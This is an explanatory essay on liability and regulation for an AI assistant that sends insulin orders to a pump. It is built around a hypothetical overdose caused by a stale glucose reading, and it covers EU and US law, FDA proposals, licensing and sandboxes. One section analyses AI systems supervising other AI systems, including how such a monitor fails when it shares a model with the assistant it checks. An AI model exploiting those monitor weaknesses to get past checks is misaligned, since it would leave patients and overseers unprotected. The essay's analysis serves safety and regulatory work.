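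*Garcia* helps the woman more than *Rodgers* does, because her complaint is about an order the assistant sent to a machine, not an idea it expressed. *Lowe v. Cerner* (2022) may be closer to her case, since it also involved ordinary-looking software that mishandled a time. A federal appeals court revived a claim over hospital ordering software that had scheduled a patient's oxygen monitoring for the next morning, when the surgeon had wanted it to be continuous.

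Legislators have sought both to expand and to limit AI developers' liability. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and let injured people sue in federal court. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would instead protect developers from some claims when professionals such as doctors use their systems, if the developers disclose certain information. It is aimed at professional use, so it would do little for A when a patient doses herself at home. Since January 2026, California law has barred companies that develop, modify or use an AI system from arguing in their defense that it caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation and fault.

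### When federal approval blocks a claim

Federal law can preempt, or block, a patient's state-law suit against a device manufacturer. Since 1976, it has barred states from imposing device safety requirements that are "different from, or in addition to" federal ones. A court judgment that a device needed a safer design can count as such a requirement.

In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court allowed a woman's claims over a failed pacemaker to proceed. The pacemaker had reached the market through the 510(k) route, which does not require a device to have a specific design.

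*Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) concerned a balloon catheter that burst in a patient's artery. The FDA had given the catheter premarket approval, the full review for class III devices, and the manufacturer needed the agency's permission for design changes that affected safety. The US Supreme Court held that federal law barred the patient's claims about the catheter's design and labelling. According to the Court, the FDA spent an average of 1,200 hours on each premarket approval review, compared with 20 on a 510(k) submission.

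*Riegel* allows "parallel" claims, in which a manufacturer broke a federal requirement and state law imposes the same duty. A patient could sue, for example, because a pump did not match its approved specifications. But she cannot sue merely because the manufacturer misled the FDA, since the federal government enforces the rule against doing so.

As a result, patients with the riskiest devices may have the fewest claims, which can seem backwards. The majority in *Riegel* reasoned that a jury sees only the injured patient, while the FDA also considers patients who benefit from the device. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissented, arguing that Congress passed the 1976 law to protect patients and had not meant to take away their remedies. Her objection is strongest when a problem appears after approval, because the FDA could not have weighed a risk that nobody knew about.

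D's pump is in class II, so *Lohr* probably allows a claim against D. D might argue that the FDA's special controls for pumps with outside controllers are specific enough to block some claims. Courts have occasionally accepted such arguments for class II products, as in *Papike v. Tambrands* (1997), a case about required warnings on tampons. But many of the pump controls state a goal, such as secure pairing, and leave the design to the manufacturer.

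If A avoids device law and never takes its assistant through the FDA, it does not get the legal protection that full FDA approval would bring. Europe has no equivalent protection, so a patient can still claim that the device was defective even if a notified body has certified it.

### The overdose under European law

Suppose the woman lives in Germany and bought all the products in 2027. The evidence shows that company E's sensor lost its connection, company C's connector passed on the last reading with its timestamp, and B's new model ignored the timestamp. C sells the connector for use with D's pump, and A makes no medical claims.

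Her strongest claim is against A, whose product ordered a drug based on a reading 48 minutes old. A would probably argue that nobody is entitled to expect a general assistant to dose insulin safely, and that dosing was not a foreseeable use. This defence depends on what A could have known. Usage records showing thousands of pump commands, or a directory listing for C's connector, would badly weaken it. A cannot avoid liability by blaming B's update, because A chose the model and is liable for defects in components within its control. As evidence, she would need the conversation, A's instructions to the model and any tests of the new version.

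To hold B liable, she would have to show that the model itself was defective and made A's assistant defective. B has a better defence than A because it can argue that a general model will sometimes overlook a time, and that A should have had ordinary software check the reading before any order. The Directive exempts a component maker that proves the defect was due to the finished product's design. B's defence would be weaker if its own tests had shown the new weakness and it had not told A.

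C passed on the time correctly, so the claim against it would be that a connector sold for insulin orders should have blocked stale ones. C would answer that it only translated a decision made elsewhere, but it can't say that it never expected insulin dosing. If the connector is an accessory under the MDR, its lack of a device certificate also breaches a mandatory safety requirement, and the court may presume it defective. If C had been a volunteer publishing free code, the Directive would not apply to it, and A would be liable for defects in that code only if A had built it into its own product.

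The claim against D is that its pump should not have accepted remote insulin orders without a recent glucose reading or a confirmation on the pump. D would reply that 6 units is an ordinary dose, that the pump delivered it accurately and that D never agreed to the connection. The last point means D is not liable for defects in the assistant, but a court can still find the pump defective if D should have expected assistants to control it. D's risk analysis, earlier complaints and the safeguards on comparable pumps would be the useful evidence.

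E faces the least risk of liability. A lost signal is not necessarily a defect, and E can show that the sensor recorded the time of its last reading. To hold E liable, she would need evidence that the sensor failed to show the interruption or lost its connection unusually often.

The companies may also argue that the patient was at fault because she approved the dose. A court can reduce or refuse compensation for an injured person's own fault, but to decide, it would need to know what the approval screen showed. If the screen did not show how old the reading was, there is little reason to reduce her compensation. A company's liability is not reduced because another company contributed to the harm.

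Suppose her losses are €40,000, and the court finds A and B liable but reduces the total by 10% for her own fault. She can collect the full €36,000 from either company. If A pays, it can try to recover part of the money from B, but she does not have to wait for that dispute to end.

### The overdose under American law

The same events in an American state produce a similar list of defendants but somewhat different arguments:

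| Party | Claim | Best defence | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, assistant | Unsafe design, missing warning, or negligence in adopting an untested model | The assistant is not a product, and A could not foresee insulin dosing | Instructions, update tests, usage records |
| B, model | Defective component, or negligent testing | B supplied a sound general model and had no part in the pump function | Test results, and records of any help B gave A |
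| C, connector | Unsafe design, because it forwarded an insulin order without a freshness check | It passed on the right value and time, and A's assistant chose the dose | Code, message log, advertising |
| D, pump | Unsafe design or inadequate warning | The pump worked, and another company's product caused the harm | Risk analysis, complaints, FDA submission |
| E, sensor | Failure to make the lost signal clear | The sensor recorded the interruption correctly | Sensor log and alerts |
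| The patient | None against her, but defendants will say she was partly at fault | The screen did not show that the reading was old | Screenshot, and expert evidence on the approval screen |

A again looks most exposed to liability, but the woman's case depends on whether the court treats the assistant as a product. If it does, she can argue that a freshness check was a feasible and safer design. If it doesn't, she needs to prove negligence, perhaps by showing that A switched to B's new model without testing any of the tool calls its customers used.

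B would rely on the rule that a component supplier is liable if the component itself was defective, or if the supplier substantially participated in integrating it into a product and the integration made the product defective. Renting out a model on standard terms involves little participation. If B's engineers had helped A tune the model for health devices, that could count as substantial participation.

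D could cite *O'Neil v. Crane* (2012), in which California's highest court held that a manufacturer is generally not liable for harm from another company's product unless its own product contributed substantially to the harm or it participated substantially in creating the harmful combination. The woman would argue that the pump contributed substantially by accepting any authenticated order. A "works with your AI assistant" advertising campaign by D would look like participation in creating the combination.

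States also differ in how they divide damages among several liable companies. Some let the patient collect the full amount from one company, while others limit each company to its own share. If C is bankrupt and a jury finds it 30% responsible, she may never receive that 30% in a state that limits each company to its share. Most states reduce compensation when the injured person was careless, and many refuse it once her share of the fault reaches about half. In a few states, any carelessness can defeat a negligence claim altogether.

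### If she had not tapped "approve"

If A's app had sent the order without asking, the claim against A would be stronger in both systems. A could no longer argue that an informed user made the final decision, and she could add that a safe design would have asked her. Her own fault would hardly count, although A might point out that she had earlier pressed "always allow". That argument is weak if the button was not clearly labelled as covering insulin.

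The change makes less difference to D, because the pump receives the same authenticated order with or without the tap. But if D could have required confirmation on the pump itself, its failure to do so would be easier to criticise without the tap.

### If a hospital had connected the assistant

Suppose instead that the woman is a hospital patient, the hospital has connected the assistant to her insulin pump, and a nurse approves the dose. The patient is then very unlikely to be at fault. She still has her product claims, and she can add a fault claim against the hospital.

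In the United States, the patient would need an expert to testify that the nurse departed from the standard of care. The nurse could respond that other competent nurses would have approved the same screen. A hospital is generally liable for its employees' negligence, and in many states it also has its own duty to choose safe equipment and supervise its use. Even if the patient could not prove that the nurse was careless, she might still win because the hospital relied on an approval step that did not show the age of the data. The hospital's risk assessment would be important evidence. An expert could also use a voluntary standard such as IEC 80001-1 to explain what a careful hospital would have done, although ignoring the standard does not prove negligence.

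A clinician who follows an AI recommendation is also responsible for considering facts the software lacks. Managed Healthcare Executive gives the example of a sepsis algorithm that recommends fluids without data on the patient's kidney failure, which could make the fluids fatal. A doctor who knew about the kidney failure could hardly defend the treatment by citing the algorithm.

American hospitals usually provide a service rather than sell products, so courts rarely hold them strictly liable for defective equipment. In Europe, the Directive's definition of a manufacturer includes someone who makes a product for their own use, and the recitals cover products made for publicly funded services. A hospital that wrote its own connector could therefore be liable without fault if the connector was defective. If the hospital only used A's and C's products without substantially modifying them, the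 patient would have to prove fault under national law.

### If the pump had carried a warning

D might have printed a clear warning not to let third-party software control the pump. In Europe, the court would consider the warning, but a warning alone does not make an otherwise defective product safe. If D knew that thousands of patients ignored it and a simple confirmation step would have protected them, the injured patient could still argue that the pump was defective.

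The position is similar under American law, which treats failure to warn and defective design as separate claims. The warning would probably defeat a claim that D had failed to warn her, but it would not automatically defeat one about the pump's design, especially if D could foresee that people would ignore the instruction.

If she had read the warning, it would weaken her case against all the companies, because they could argue that she knowingly took a risk. The warning would also weaken C's defense, because C sold a connector for a pump whose manufacturer prohibited outside control. C would need to explain why it thought its product was safe anyway. A would have less to explain, unless it featured the connector or knew about the warning.

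### What contracts and terms of use can shift

A's terms might forbid customers to use the assistant for medical treatment and disclaim liability for injuries. In Europe, the disclaimer has no effect on her claim under the Directive. The ban on medical use may affect what use was foreseeable and whether she was at fault, but a court will also look at how A designed and promoted the assistant.

American courts generally refuse to let a seller disclaim strict liability when a defective product injures a consumer. In some states, they are more likely to enforce terms that exclude liability for negligence, which gives A another reason to argue that its assistant is not a product. Hospitals have more trouble enforcing such terms. In *Tunkl v. Regents* (1963), California's highest court refused to enforce a release that a hospital had required patients to sign before treatment. A technology company's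 terms can still require private arbitration, which often means no jury and little public record of what went wrong.

Contracts between companies have more effect. B could promise to indemnify A, which means reimbursing A for certain claims, or it could limit its own payments. In the German example, suppose A pays the woman €36,000 and B's fair share is half. A would normally seek €18,000 from B, but if their contract caps B's contribution at €5,000, A bears the other €31,000. The woman still receives the full €36,000.

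The same applies to a hospital that agrees to indemnify A for any use with medical devices. The agreement can move the final cost to the hospital without stopping the patient from suing A. Before signing, the hospital should check whether its insurer covers that promise, since a malpractice policy may not pay for harm caused by another company's defective software.

The Directive expressly allows one such arrangement for small software suppliers. If C is a small company and A builds C's connector into the assistant, A can agree in advance not to recover compensation from C, but the woman could still sue C directly.

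## Proposals for regulating assistants that command several devices

Compensation comes only after an injury, and the woman in the hypothetical overdose might have to sue several companies to get it. Other proposals would assign responsibility in advance for testing an assistant and for the commands it gives. Researchers have suggested new rules for AI systems that coordinate other devices, and the FDA has asked for views on how to regulate generative AI, but neither has changed the law so far.

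### Five kinds of AI in intensive care

Freyer and colleagues sort intensive care AI by how many kinds of task a system performs and how many patients and devices it handles. They arrive at five groups, which they call paradigms:

| Paradigm | Example | Likely risk class |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow AI, one patient | Predicts low blood pressure from bedside readings | EU: IIa to IIb; US: II |
| Narrow AI, several patients | Ranks the unit's patients by their risk of getting worse | EU: IIa to IIb; US: II |
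| Broad AI, one patient | Combines notes, tests and vital signs to suggest a diagnosis | EU: IIa to III; US: II |
| Broad AI, several patients | Flags problems across the unit and drafts a task list for each patient | EU: IIa to III; US: II |
| Orchestrating AI | Reads bedside devices, activates other AI tools, alerts staff and starts scans | Impossible to define under current rules |

Every approved product they found for intensive care was narrow, but some broad products are on sale anyway. One example they give is Glass Health, a tool for health professionals. They would count it as a medical device, at least in the European Union, but it lacked the necessary approval.

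Freyer and colleagues think that device law can still cover a broad system if it remains a single application with a clear purpose, although its varying answers and invented facts make approval difficult. An orchestrating system is not limited in this way. It might combine a sepsis predictor with an infusion pump and later use different tools, but regulators assess one specific product under device law. Article 22 of the MDR, the European rule on devices that a company sells as a set, is written for sets that don't change. The AI Act would probably apply to much of an orchestrating system, but legislators wrote it for every industry and it does not fully address patient safety.

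"Impossible to define" may be slightly too strong, since in Europe the most dangerous declared use would determine the risk class. The bigger difficulty is that a notified body would have to assess behaviour that depends on whatever equipment the system finds.

The bedtime assistant does not fit neatly into any of the groups. It serves one patient, but it coordinates products from several companies, as an orchestrating system does. Freyer and colleagues describe orchestration across a whole hospital unit, but a sensor and a pump on one person are enough to cause the same problem.

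### Approving the parts and the whole

Freyer and colleagues propose modular approval, in which each part with a medical function would still go through ordinary device approval. The parts would also have to work together reliably, and regulators would treat the orchestrating AI as a supervisory layer with its own requirements. A manufacturer could update a part through existing procedures, such as a change control plan, but someone would also have to consider the effect on the whole system.

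Approving each tool separately does not ensure that they are safe together. In a hypothetical case, an orchestrating system uses one approved tool to order fluids and another to set a ventilator. A patient's blood pressure falls, so the fluid tool orders more fluid. Some of it collects in his lungs and his oxygen drops, so the ventilator tool raises the air pressure. Higher pressure in the chest can reduce the flow of blood back to the heart, so his blood pressure falls again and the fluid tool orders still more. Both tools work as designed, and every command is within its permitted range.

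Nobody could test every combination of tools in advance. Ten approved tools can form 1,013 different groups of two or more, without counting differences in patients and settings. A regulator would have to approve a short list of combinations or set rules that apply to all of them, such as a limit on how many treatments the system may change before a clinician looks at the patient.

Freyer and colleagues also recommend introducing such systems in stages, starting with past data and simulations, followed by supervised use on a ward and then gradually more autonomy. Staff should be able to reverse the system's actions easily, which is possible for a ventilator setting but not for insulin that a pump has already delivered.

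Modular approval also requires a company or hospital to hold the approval for the combined system. In an intensive care unit, that could be the seller of the orchestrating system or the hospital that set it up. For the woman at home, the only realistic candidate is company A, which makes the assistant.

### One AI supervising another

People can't check every decision of a system that acts continuously across a unit. Freyer and colleagues therefore discuss "agentic oversight", a concept from Kim and colleagues in which one language model supervises the output of another. Regulators could require orchestrating systems to have an independent supervisor of this kind. In the bedtime example, the supervisor would check the proposed 6 units and the reading behind them and, if something looked wrong, block the order and wake the woman.

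The protection depends on how independent the supervisor is from the assistant. Suppose, using invented rates, that the assistant proposes one dangerous order in every 1,000 and the supervisor catches 90% of them. For every 10,000 orders proposed, one dangerous order would then reach the pump. But if both run on company B's new model, they may both ignore the time of a reading. A supervisor that caught only 10% of those errors would let through 9 dangerous orders in every 10,000, compared with 10 if there were no supervisor. The supervisor would also miss the problem if company C's connector had dropped the time before either model received the data.

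Ordinary code is a better safeguard than a supervising model wherever someone can write the rule down. A program that rejects readings more than ten minutes old will do so every time, as long as it receives each reading's timestamp. A supervising model could be more useful for a problem like the simulated insulin leak, in which each order looked reasonable and only the pattern over two days was wrong.

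Freyer and colleagues recognise that the supervisor can also fail by missing an error, raising a false alarm or intervening without effect. They want records of such failures, clear responsibility for them and a way for people to override the system. A manufacturer would therefore be accountable for the supervisor as well. The FDA has asked whether supervisory agents could help monitor devices after sale, and Hall Render notes that the agency expects such tools to need evaluation too.

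### The FDA's two axes of risk

The FDA raised that question in its August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI devices. The paper sets no policy, and the FDA leaves open whether it has the legal authority to do what the paper describes. Lenz (2026) thinks the paper's ideas for testing devices before sale fit existing procedures, but its ideas for monitoring them afterwards may need new powers (*Regulating a Moving Target*).

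Formal policy could be months or years away, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance came years later. Until then, it made policy through decisions on individual products.

The paper's central idea is a grid for judging the risk of a software function. One axis is what the function does: give information, direct someone to act, act under a health professional's supervision, or act fully autonomously. The other is how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output, from limited to severe.

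Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reproduces some of the FDA's examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low, while advice on adjusting background insulin ranks high even though the software only gives information. The grid also ranks an AI that prescribes antibiotics for a confirmed strep infection below one that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke, although both act autonomously.

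The FDA has not placed an assistant that commands a pump, but its examples suggest the following:

| What the assistant does | Activity | Consequences of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Shows last night's glucose | Non-directive information | Usually limited |
| Tells the woman to take 6 units | Directs action | Severe |
| Sends the order after a nurse approves it | Acts under professional supervision | Severe |
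| Sends the order after the woman approves it | Between supervised and autonomous | Severe |
| Adjusts her insulin all night | Acts autonomously | Severe |

The bedtime order falls between two steps because the FDA's category for supervised action mentions a health professional, not a patient. According to Arnold & Porter, the agency is considering whether functions for patients carry more risk, since patients may be less able to judge an output. This woman doses insulin every day, so a fact missing from her screen may be a bigger problem than her ability to judge the output.

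An assistant can also move along the activity axis during a conversation. If the woman asks why her glucose rises at night, the assistant may begin with general causes and end with a dose. Hall Render reports that greater specificity can make an output more directive, even if it avoids words like "should". Adding "talk to your doctor" may make no difference.

The grid can't show whether a system is safe enough to use. It would put a certified insulin controller that works through the night in the same corner as A's assistant, yet the FDA already authorises such controllers, which have a manufacturer that tests them and is accountable for them. Covington adds that the FDA has not explained how the grid relates to the agency's three risk classes, or which generative functions are medical devices.

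### Testing an AI's competence

A company can't test a general assistant on every request it might receive. The FDA reasons that medical schools and licensing bodies can't test doctors on every case either, so it is considering a method like theirs. The company would test a sample of the skills its device needs, confirm the results in realistic conditions and repeat some of the tests later.

Innolitics lists ten areas for these tests, from which the company would choose according to the device's purpose and risk. They include recognising emergencies, staying within the device's purpose, expressing uncertainty, calculating doses and giving consistent answers when a user rephrases a question. A separate area for agents covers whether they plan safely, detect errors in their tools and stop for human approval before an irreversible action. Giving an agent an outdated glucose reading would be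 a natural test in this area.

A system that acts often needs many tests, because even a low error rate can lead to repeated unsafe orders. Suppose A runs the bedtime request 3,000 times with old readings and the assistant never sends an unsafe order. A could then be about 95% confident that the error rate under those conditions was below 1 in 1,000. But if a patient's assistant met such a reading ten times a day, a rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean an unsafe order every 100 days on average.

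The company would then confirm the results in one of five ways, ranging from a comparison with past cases to a prospective study. In "shadow deployment", the device runs alongside normal care without affecting it. A could let its assistant propose doses all night while a certified controller treated the patient. This would reveal orders based on old readings without putting anyone at risk. It would reveal less about the rest of the night, because the patient's glucose would reflect the controller's doses rather than the assistant's.

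The FDA would evaluate the finished product as people use it, not the underlying model alone. This is sensible because a connector can lose the time of a reading that the model would otherwise have handled correctly. But in the bedtime example, the woman put the product together herself. Unless A declares which connectors and pumps its assistant works with, nobody can say which product the FDA should test.

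Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, strongly supports the idea of accepting more uncertainty before sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. It argues that a study before sale measures only one version of a product, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. Lenz doubts that the FDA will go far in this direction, because the agency has long formally allowed a similar trade-off but has been reluctant to use it. Caution seems right for insulin, because although monitoring can reveal a faulty update within days, it may do so by detecting overdoses that have already happened.

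### Files on foundation models and questions about agents

A company that builds a device on another company's model often can't see how the supplier trained or tested it. To help, the FDA has suggested that model companies submit confidential filings, which it calls master files. Hall Render lists possible contents, including the model's design, where its training data came from, known failures, results for different groups of patients and commitments about updates. A device company could refer to the file in its own application with the model company's permission.

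The file would not authorise the model for medical use, and the device company would still have to prove that its product was safe. B would have little reason to take part. The FDA acknowledges this problem when it asks what would make a voluntary file useful. Innolitics suggests that model companies could use the files to attract medical customers. That might work for a start-up's insulin controller. But A does not submit an application that could refer to B's file, so the file would do nothing about the update before the overdose.

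The FDA's questions about agents are the most relevant to A's assistant. The agency asks whether systems that take several steps, use outside tools and leave fewer chances for human review need extra evaluation. Hall Render says an agent's function would meet the legal definition of a device if, for example, it controlled another medical device. It advises companies to consider a tool's realistic outputs and whether it takes action, as well as their own claims about it. If the FDA adopted that approach, A would find it harder to rely on having said nothing about insulin. Covington reports that the agency has so far proposed no separate framework for agents.

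### What commenters told the FDA

The agency received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to *GenAI* by RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation.

The most detailed industry response is the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). The Chamber represents device makers, model companies and health systems, among others. It supports using the two axes to plan tests and manage risk, but doesn't want them to become a new classification system. It also worries that a small difference in how a company describes its product could lead to much heavier requirements, which would encourage companies to design products to avoid the stricter category. A company might, for example, add an approval button mainly to keep its product from being classed as "autonomous".

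The Chamber opposes treating every function for patients as riskier. It wants the FDA to consider what happens between an output and a treatment, including who reviews the output and how urgent the decision is. The bedtime order would still rank as high-risk by that standard, because it leads to an immediate dose and only a sleepy patient reviews it. The Chamber also prefers tests of specific tasks to a general judgement of "competency", which could suggest that a system has human-like abilities.

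Vaidya reported that healthcare providers wanted developers to be accountable for these devices. The American Medical Association has called for risk-based oversight that protects patients and supports responsible innovation.

Patients' positions are clearer from an earlier consultation on monitoring AI devices, which closed in December 2025. MedTech Dive reports that patients asked for stronger reporting after devices are sold, medical groups wanted manufacturers to do it, and device companies asked the FDA to use its existing rules, but no group offered to do more reporting itself. Al-Faruque (2025), in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*, described a similar earlier dispute in which AdvaMed, the device industry's lobby group, thought the FDA's powers were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted new pathways.

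Some lawyers question whether the FDA has authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*. Because American states license doctors and the FDA regulates products, an AI that diagnoses and treats patients could fall under both state and FDA oversight. A competence test modelled on medical training makes this overlap more obvious.

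### Who would answer under the alternatives

The FDA's paper is mostly about how to assess a device once a company accepts that it makes one. Other approaches differ in whom they would make responsible:

| Approach | Who would answer for a wrong dose | What someone would assess |
|---|---|---|
| Certify the assistant | A | The finished assistant, for each declared treatment |
| Certify only the connector | C, if the connector's checks fail | Dose limits, freshness checks and logs |
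| Let pumps admit only approved controllers | The controller's manufacturer, or D if the pump admits the wrong one | The controller, and how the pump recognises it |
| License the AI like a clinician | The company that holds the licence | General competence, with repeat tests |
| Enforcement discretion | The manufacturer, with fewer duties in practice | Little before sale |
| Voluntary pathway | The company that joins | Evidence suited to the product |
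| Sandbox | The developer and the trial's other participants | A trial version, and the rules themselves |

Certifying the assistant would give the patient the clearest answer about who is accountable, since A's product chose the dose. But A sells one assistant for everything from recipes to programming. If certification became too burdensome, A might block medical devices entirely, and some patients would turn to home-made alternatives with no manufacturer.

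The regulator could reduce that burden by certifying only the dosing function. Innolitics describes UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025, as a conversational AI built around a fixed medical protocol. (The US health department apparently doesn't count UpDoc as a generative AI device, since a spokesperson said in September 2026 that the FDA had authorised none.) A could build something similar, with the assistant handling the conversation and a tested program setting the dose. But A would have to choose to seek certification, or a legislature would have to require it for any assistant that can send treatment commands.

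Certifying only the connector would be cheaper, and would have prevented the bedtime overdose if the certificate had required a freshness check. It would do less to prevent an overdose when the reading is fresh but the dose is badly chosen. One could reply that a partial safeguard is better than none, and that C could add a cap on remotely ordered insulin. The harder problem is finding someone to hold the certificate. If C is a volunteer, nobody may be willing to pay for the tests or answer for the connector afterwards.

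### Letting the pump decide who may command it

The pump could solve part of that problem by rejecting dose commands from any controller or connector without a valid digital certificate. This has a practical advantage over the other approaches because it doesn't depend on A's claims about its assistant. D already has a manufacturer's duties, and a regulator could make the check a condition of selling the pump.

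It would also give D considerable power. D could turn away competitors to protect its own controller, and Tidepool's long search for a pump partner shows how much depends on such decisions. The law could require D to admit every controller that meets published criteria and let a regulator settle disputes. A strict check would also shut out patients who build their own systems, some of whom benefit from them. This problem is harder to solve, because exempting patients who accept the risk would preserve their choice but could also let them connect A's assistant.

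The check would also fail if the assistant operated D's own phone app. Asking the wearer to confirm the dose on the pump would help, but the confirmation would not show her how old the reading was unless the pump also received the reading and displayed its age.

### Licensing an AI like a clinician

According to Innolitics, the FDA's paper cites a licensing proposal by Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel. In one respect, licensing suits a broad assistant better than ordinary certification, because a licence can cover a wide range of work without a test of every possible case, as it does for doctors.

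However, exams for people rely on the fact that a doctor who recognises a difficult problem once will usually recognise it again the next day, and this may not be true of AI. In the simulated insulin leak, the model replaced the faulty infusion set the first time but not when the leak returned. Supporters could answer that a licence need not depend on an exam alone. As Lenz describes it, the FDA's approach also draws on supervised practice, periodic re-evaluation and public reporting, which could reveal such failures over time.

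A licence also works partly because the holder can lose it. A doctor who harms patients may lose her income and reputation, but a model has neither, so the licence would have to bind A. A would then need to report errors, pay for repeat tests and withdraw the assistant from medical use if it failed. A device manufacturer has much the same duties, and the main difference would be how broad the licence was.

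### Lighter rules and trial schemes

Regulators can also leave some requirements unenforced. Freyer and colleagues report a proposal to extend this "enforcement discretion" to low-risk AI, which would leave regulators more time for dangerous products. An assistant that only displays glucose readings might qualify, but one new credential could let it command a pump. A regulator could limit the exemption to products that are technically unable to send commands, but it would still have to check that they remain unable to do so.

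Freyer and colleagues credit Cho and colleagues with proposing a voluntary pathway in which developers choose a review that suits their product's design and risks. A company that denies making a medical device has little reason to volunteer, but it might if the pathway offered a benefit such as earlier access to the market. The FDA already makes a similar offer, through its TEMPO pilot, to companies that collect data from real use.

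Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, wants Congress to create separate rules for AI that academic medical centres develop and use themselves. He argues that regulators should neither treat these systems as commercial devices nor leave them unregulated, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. Three experts RAPS interviewed supported the idea. Such rules would suit a hospital that built an assistant for its own pumps, because the hospital could test the combination and take responsibility for it. A hospital that subscribed to A's assistant would not control enough of the system to do the same.

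Regulators who don't yet know what to require can start with a sandbox, a controlled trial in which developers test a product under lighter rules and the regulator learns from the results. Britain's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, runs one for medical AI called the AI Airlock. It had reached its second phase when Freyer and colleagues wrote in early 2026, but no system specific to intensive care had joined. They also note that the AI Act gave each EU member state until August 2026 to establish at least one AI sandbox.

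A sandbox for assistants could examine how precisely a developer must state the intended purpose. A developer might submit one version for "helping with diabetes", another for adjusting insulin in adults, and a third for adjusting insulin with one named pump and sensor. Testers could then check whether each description was specific enough to determine which doses counted as errors. The results might not apply to patients at home, since sandbox participants are usually carefully chosen and closely supervised. The sandbox could address this by including some patients who use the assistant at night without staff nearby, provided that a certified controller delivered the insulin and the assistant only proposed doses.
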